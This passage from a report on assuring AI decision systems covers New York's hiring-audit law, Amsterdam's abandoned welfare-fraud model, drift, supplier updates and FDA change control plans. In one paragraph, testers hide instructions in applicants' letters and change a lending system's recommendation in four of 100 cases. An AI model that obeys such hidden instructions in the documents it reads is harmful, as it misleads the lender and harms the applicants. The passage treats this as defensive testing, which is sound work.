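Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law applies only if a tool's output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrides conclusions from other factors. An employer whose managers consider a score alongside interviews can conclude that it is exempt. If its website has no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

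The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city's reviewers found one problem at 32 companies, where the comptroller's auditors found 17. It also reports that only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls to the complaints line reached the right place, and that the city had received two complaints in all. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because rejected candidates seldom know that a tool was involved, let alone that it needed an audit.

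DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The agency responsible has since gained money, staff and a more combative commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect tougher enforcement of the laws the agency oversees.

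## How is assurance renewed as a system changes?

A New York employer may rely on a bias audit for a year, but its hiring tool can change the week after the audit. Similarly, the lender's test evidence covers version 1.0 of its system and last year's applicants, and both will change. The lender therefore has to repeat a cycle of identifying risks, testing for them, correcting faults, retesting, releasing the system under limits and monitoring it. It adds whatever the monitoring finds to its list of risks.

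Suppose the lender starts with the system's worst fault, its 20% error rate for self-employed applicants. Testers find that the system treats months without income as a warning sign, so they add an instruction that irregular income can be normal. They then test version 1.1 on a fresh random sample, because they designed the correction around failures in the old sample.

| Wrong recommendations | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
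|---|---|---|
| 240 self-employed applicants | 48 (20%) | 14 (5.8%) |
| 1,760 other applicants | 12 (0.7%) | 35 (2.0%) |
| All 2,000 | 60 (3.0%) | 49 (2.5%) |

The correction worked for self-employed applicants and the overall error rate fell, but errors for everybody else almost tripled. Perhaps the system now also disregards gaps in the pay of employees who have just lost their jobs. A team that retested only the self-employed would have missed the increase. The lender could apply the new instruction only to applicants who say they are self-employed, but would then have to test again.

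### The British government's framework

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) is a framework for this cycle that divides a system's life into seven phases. Mibin Boban, who chairs a community of software testers across British government departments, wrote it with a working group. Bias can enter in any phase, so the lender might plan a check for each.

| Phase | Main work | A bias check for the lender |
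|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | List the risks and set targets | Name the groups to compare and the largest acceptable gap |
| Data collection and preparation | Check that the data are complete, lawful and representative | Compare each group's share of the test sample with its share of applicants |
| Model development and training | Test on data held back from training | Run paired prompts on each draft of the instructions |
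| Validation and verification | Test the whole system before release | Compare wrong recommendations between groups |
| Operational readiness | Show that staff can override the system and shut it down | Check that staff can find and reverse every decision a biased version affected |
| Deployment | Repeat key tests in the live setting and record who approved the release | Confirm that the live software accepts foreign addresses and names with accents |
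| Monitoring | Track performance, incidents and drift | Compare refusals, errors and complaints by group every quarter |

The phases cover when to test, and nine modules cover what to test: data and inputs, functionality, bias and fairness, explainability, robustness under attack, speed and efficiency, integration with other software, user acceptance and ethical review, and continuous monitoring. Teams choose modules according to the type of system and its risks. For example, a simple eligibility rule might need little adversarial testing.

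Boban asks policy and legal staff to review the fairness results with the technical team. If a gap between groups remains, someone must deliberately accept it and record why. This rule is useful because gaps that nobody has formally accepted tend to become permanent.

The framework is voluntary, and its numbers are illustrative. For example, it describes a test report that shows no gap larger than 3% between groups. Checking such a limit requires a large enough sample. With 240 self-employed applicants and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points, so the lender could barely check a 3-point limit.

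### Bias outside the model

An audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, shows how much auditors can miss if they check only the model. The agency's analysts search a commercial platform called TalentClue for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

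Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the men's rate. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, yet none appear in the records. An impact ratio calculated from those records wouldn't show their absence, because people missing from the data have no selection rate. Analysts kept no record of their search terms, and nobody recorded whom each search left out.

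The results also changed over time, with the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrinking from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An auditor who visited once would have reported a serious problem or a small one, depending on the year. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because 24% of the records don't give the candidate's gender.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam went through most of the cycle with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project and published their findings in 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistics, and MIT Technology Review's story, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create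 Fair Welfare AI* (2025), gives the history.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors.

The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 factors, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged any score above 0.56. The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could have learned any prejudice in the investigators' judgements.

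The city judged fairness by the share of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model, below, show how much depended on that choice.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| People wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| People wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
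| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because a flag against them was more likely to be wrong.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a decision. Unlike the model, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

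To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. Suppose the data held 500 Western applicants, 200 of them worth investigating, and 500 non-Western applicants, 300 of them worth investigating (these numbers are invented). A standard method counts each of the 200 as 1.25 people and each of the 300 as 0.83. Among applicants not worth investigating, it counts each Western applicant as 0.83 people and each non-Western applicant as 1.25. After weighting, each group has about 250 people worth investigating and 250 not, so the data gives the model less basis for associating a non-Western background with risk.

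After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and Lighthouse Reports found that at least one got worse. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the difference grew. The city told reporters that its own analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

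Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city listed the model in a public register of government algorithms. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process does on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judges applications better than staff do.

Neither claim held in the live pilot in mid-2023, in which the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate. Its bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

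The training data explains part of the failure. More than half of the training records were of people worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data will probably flag too many people unless somebody raises its threshold. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may account for some of the 22% gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, the 95% interval for the gap would run from 9% fewer wrong flags for women to 64% more. If it wrongly flagged 30%, the interval would run from 5% more to 42% more. The published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers separately reviewed the same applications. If caseworkers didn't, the city had no comparison group and couldn't tell whether the applicants had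 changed or the model had failed.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but acknowledged that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot.

### Did assurance work in Amsterdam?

On one reading, the test worked. The city tried its model on a limited number of people, found that it failed, and abandoned it before it could affect everyone who applied. The project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. That is little compared with the cost of a national scandal like the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

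This account rightly credits the live pilot but overstates how well the earlier stages worked. Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its personal data commission had all approved the project. In its own tests, the city had found the model fair and accurate, and applicants whom the model wrongly flagged in the pilot then faced real investigations. The city has also not fully updated the public record. When it last changed the Algorithm Register entry, in September 2025, the entry listed the model as out of use but still described it as fairer and more accurate than staff.

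Others thought the project should never have begun. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to discontinue it in March 2022, before the first bias results. The council thought the project affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The arithmetic gives the council some support. Among 1,600 applications, 3% is 48. A model that caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 10% of everybody else would flag about 38 fraudulent applicants and 155 honest ones. (The city was also looking for innocent mistakes, so more than 48 people would have been worth checking.)

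Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equalising the results for migrants overall could still leave migrant women worse off. He also questioned whether a government should use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. A Dutch court had already halted another welfare-fraud system, SyRI, in February 2020. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court held that the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. The court did not need proof that SyRI was biased to reach that ruling, though the ruling doesn't settle whether Amsterdam's model was lawful.

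On whether to start at all, I think the council's objection is the stronger argument. A test can show how often a model is wrong, but not whether a city should profile people who ask it for help. Somebody has to decide that in the planning phase, and must be free to say no. Amsterdam consulted the council three times and then went ahead without its agreement.

Stopping didn't end the unfairness, because the city returned to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by the time of the 2025 investigation.

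### Drift

A system can start to fail even though nobody has altered it. Version 1.0 had an overall error rate of only 3% because just 12% of the test applicants were self-employed. If a recession pushes more people into self-employment and raises that share to 25%, the error rate becomes

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.7%, or about 5.5%.

The lender's claim of at most 5% is now false, although the system treats each applicant exactly as it did before. The claim fails once the self-employed share passes about 22%. The lender can track that share every day from the application forms, but it learns about errors only after underwriters have judged a sample.

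Boban suggests setting alerts for when recent inputs move too far from the training data, or when the rate of acceptance changes by more than a set amount. Lenders often measure such movement with the population stability index, which adds up the following for each category of applicant:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

For a rise from 12% to 25%, the index is about 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable and anything above 0.25 is a major change, so the lender would see only a moderate warning when its claim was already false. The index treats all categories alike, but a rise in self-employed applicants does far more damage than an equal rise in a group the system handles well. The lender should therefore also use each group's error rate to set its alerts.

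Drift can also change the right answer. If mortgage rates rise, a household that could have afforded a loan last year may default on the same loan now. The system's recommendation would still match the lender's written policy, so the underwriters would count it as correct. Only defaults would show that the policy was out of date, and those take months to appear.

### Updates that nobody announces

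The lender rents its language model from a supplier, which may change the model without notice. The best protection is a contract that lets the lender stay on a fixed version and gives it time to test the next one. The lender can also run the same 200 old letters through the system every night and count how many recommendations differ from a stored set of earlier ones.

Some recommendations will differ by chance alone. Suppose an unchanged model gives a different recommendation on an average of two letters a night. If the letters vary independently, seven or more would change on fewer than two nights a year, on average. An update that altered 5% of recommendations would change seven or more on about 87% of nights, so the lender would probably notice it the next morning. The count doesn't show whether the new recommendations are better or worse, so an alarm is a reason to run the full tests.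 Two hundred letters are also too few to reveal a change that affects only one unusual kind of applicant.

### Which changes call for which tests?

After each change, the lender should retest only the claims whose arguments relied on what changed. Repeating every test would take its underwriters hundreds of hours, and they would soon find reasons to skip the work. The lender can retest selectively only if its assurance case lists the conditions behind each claim.

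| Change | What the lender should retest |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Accuracy, gaps between groups, refusal letters, disclosures and attacks, followed by a short period in shadow mode |
| Staff reword the system's instructions | Accuracy, paired prompts and refusal letters |
| The lender changes its lending policy | Accuracy, after underwriters decide the sample again under the new policy |
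| A designer changes the officers' screen | How often officers catch mistakes |
| The system gains access to another database | Disclosures, hidden instructions and permissions |
| The lender starts advertising to students | Accuracy on a new sample of students' applications |
| Six months pass without a known change | Accuracy and gaps between groups, on recent applications |

Changes to the screen are easy to overlook because they don't change the model. But if a new layout hides the reason for a recommendation, officers may catch fewer mistakes, which would harm applicants as much as a decline in the model itself.

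The lender should keep some test cases the same each time, so that it can compare versions case by case, and draw new cases for the rest. If staff keep adjusting the system until it passes the same 2,000 applications, a pass will eventually show only that the system handles those 2,000.

### Changes approved in advance

American regulators have made this kind of planning a formal rule. A medical device manufacturer normally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that its maker improves every few months. A December 2022 law therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

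The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, and the current 2025 edition keeps them. The lender doesn't make medical devices, but it could write a similar plan for its own credit committee.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | The lender's version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes and the performance expected after them | Move to a newer release of the supplier's model, up to four times a year |
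| Modification protocol | How to develop, test and introduce each change, with pass marks set beforehand | At most 80 errors on 2,000 fresh applications, an error rate for the self-employed no higher than the officers' 6%, and no disclosures in 30,000 tests |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks | A new model may write worse refusal letters, so underwriters read the first 200 and the old version stays ready for a month |

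The limit of 80 errors keeps the whole 95% confidence interval below 5%. If the lender wanted to use the system for business loans, the plan wouldn't cover that change and the committee would have to start again. The FDA's 2025 guidance is equally strict. As Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* summarises it, a manufacturer needs a new submission if a change isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's methods or pass marks.

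The FDA also recommends that test data be independent of the data used to train and tune the model, and generally come from several sites. Otherwise, a model may pass because it has learned image characteristics specific to one hospital's scanner.

Small losses can build up even under a good plan. Five successive versions could make 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 errors and all pass, although the last makes a third more errors than the first. The lender should therefore compare each new version with version 1.0 as well as with the one it replaces. Similarly, under American law, if another manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to one already on sale, it must compare its product with the version that the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan.

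These plans are spreading. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised a document on how its members might adopt them. But such a plan covers changes that the manufacturer chooses to make, so it offers little protection against a supplier's unannounced update or against drift, in which the patients change while the device stays the same. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

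### When the results disagree

After a few rounds of testing, the lender will have results that conflict. Suppose the supplier's new model scores six points higher on the finance benchmark, but errors in the lender's weekly samples have risen from 3% to 5% over two months. The lender should trust its own samples, because they measure the claim directly on the current system, with several hundred cases a month. Averaging the two results would be meaningless, because they measure different things.

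Live evidence deserves less weight when it had little chance of revealing the failure. Suppose security testers hide instructions in 100 letters and change the system's recommendation in four of them, while a year of live use produces no such case among 24,000 applications. There may be no live cases only because no applicant has tried the attack yet. Word of a working attack could spread in a day, so the assessment should rest on the four successful tests.

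A failure that nobody can explain weakens assurance by more than its effect on the estimated failure rate. If the lender sees one disclosure in 30,000 tests, the 95% bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 6,300, too high to support its claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000. Another 17,500 tests without a disclosure would restore statistical support for the claim. But those tests would mostly miss the problem if it occurs only when two officers open files at the same instant, which is rare in the test environment but common on Monday mornings.

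The lender needs to find the cause, reproduce the failure on demand, correct it and show that it no longer occurs. Until then, it should suspend the claim. Amsterdam was in a similar position after its pilot. The city could have raised the threshold and flagged fewer people, but without knowing why the bias had reversed, it had little reason to expect the next version to be fair.

Limiting a system's use can sometimes make up for missing evidence. If the lender can't yet show that the system treats self-employed applicants well, it can send their applications to officers without a recommendation. The claim then covers only the remaining applicants, for whom version 1.0 had an error rate of 0.7%. The lender also needs to check that the limit works. If 5% of the 240 self-employed applicants forget to tick the box on the form, 12 will still go through the system, which at a 20% error rate means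 two or three wrong recommendations.

A cap on loan size reduces the cost of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. An expiry date on the approval also helps, because the system goes out of service unless somebody renews the evidence. Requiring an officer to approve every decision helps only to the extent that officers catch mistakes, and the lender has to measure how often they do.

Limiting a system's use can also harm the people it no longer covers. If a lender stops using a system for self-employed applicants because of a fault, they may wait longer for a decision, and the lender has less reason to fix the fault once its performance figures exclude them. The lender should set a date by which it will either test a corrected version on these applicants or explain why it hasn't.

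### Who should do the testing?

The lender's staff are best placed to test after every change because they have access to the letters, the logs and the underwriters. But their managers want the system to pass. Outsiders have less at stake and may check what insiders haven't, as the reporters did when they examined how Amsterdam's model treated parents.

Access limits what outsiders can find. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from handing over applicants' records, so the reporters wrote the tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the reporters received only totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement of this kind. Other public bodies could copy it, but outsiders would have to trust the totals they were given. The reporters couldn't rule out that the totals were wrong, and the city failed to reproduce some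 of its own earlier results.

The Barcelona auditors could use five years of the agency's records to measure how candidates fared. They couldn't inspect how TalentClue ranked those candidates, because the supplier kept the platform's matching rules from both the auditors and the agency. A buyer has the most power to demand access to such rules before it signs the contract.

Outside assessors also need an agreed method. Kim and colleagues built one with four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each of those people, a scale for rating each stage of the work, and a template for the final report. They tried the method on a large company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method.

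The results were encouraging but preliminary. The researchers applied their own method in both trials, so someone with less training might find it harder to use. Six favourable opinions can't show that the method finds faults others miss. Kim and colleagues also don't claim to have shown that organisations with better procedures end up with better systems. Showing that would take long studies of many organisations.

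The British government hoped to expand this kind of work. In its 2025 roadmap, it valued the UK's whole AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and forecast that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. It acknowledged that independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of that market and faced many barriers. By November 2026, the government had changed, and the official website labelled the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government but had not marked it as withdrawn. Firms can still use its analysis, but they can't assume that the present government is committed to its plans.

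Paying outsiders to repeat all of the underwriters' work after every update would be wasteful, which is a reason to divide it. An outside underwriter could decide a random sample of 200 of the 2,000 test applications in about 17 hours. If the lender's staff had wrongly scored 2% of the cases in the system's favour, the sample would include at least one of them 98% of the time. The assessor should choose the sample, and the lender shouldn't know beforehand which applications are in it.
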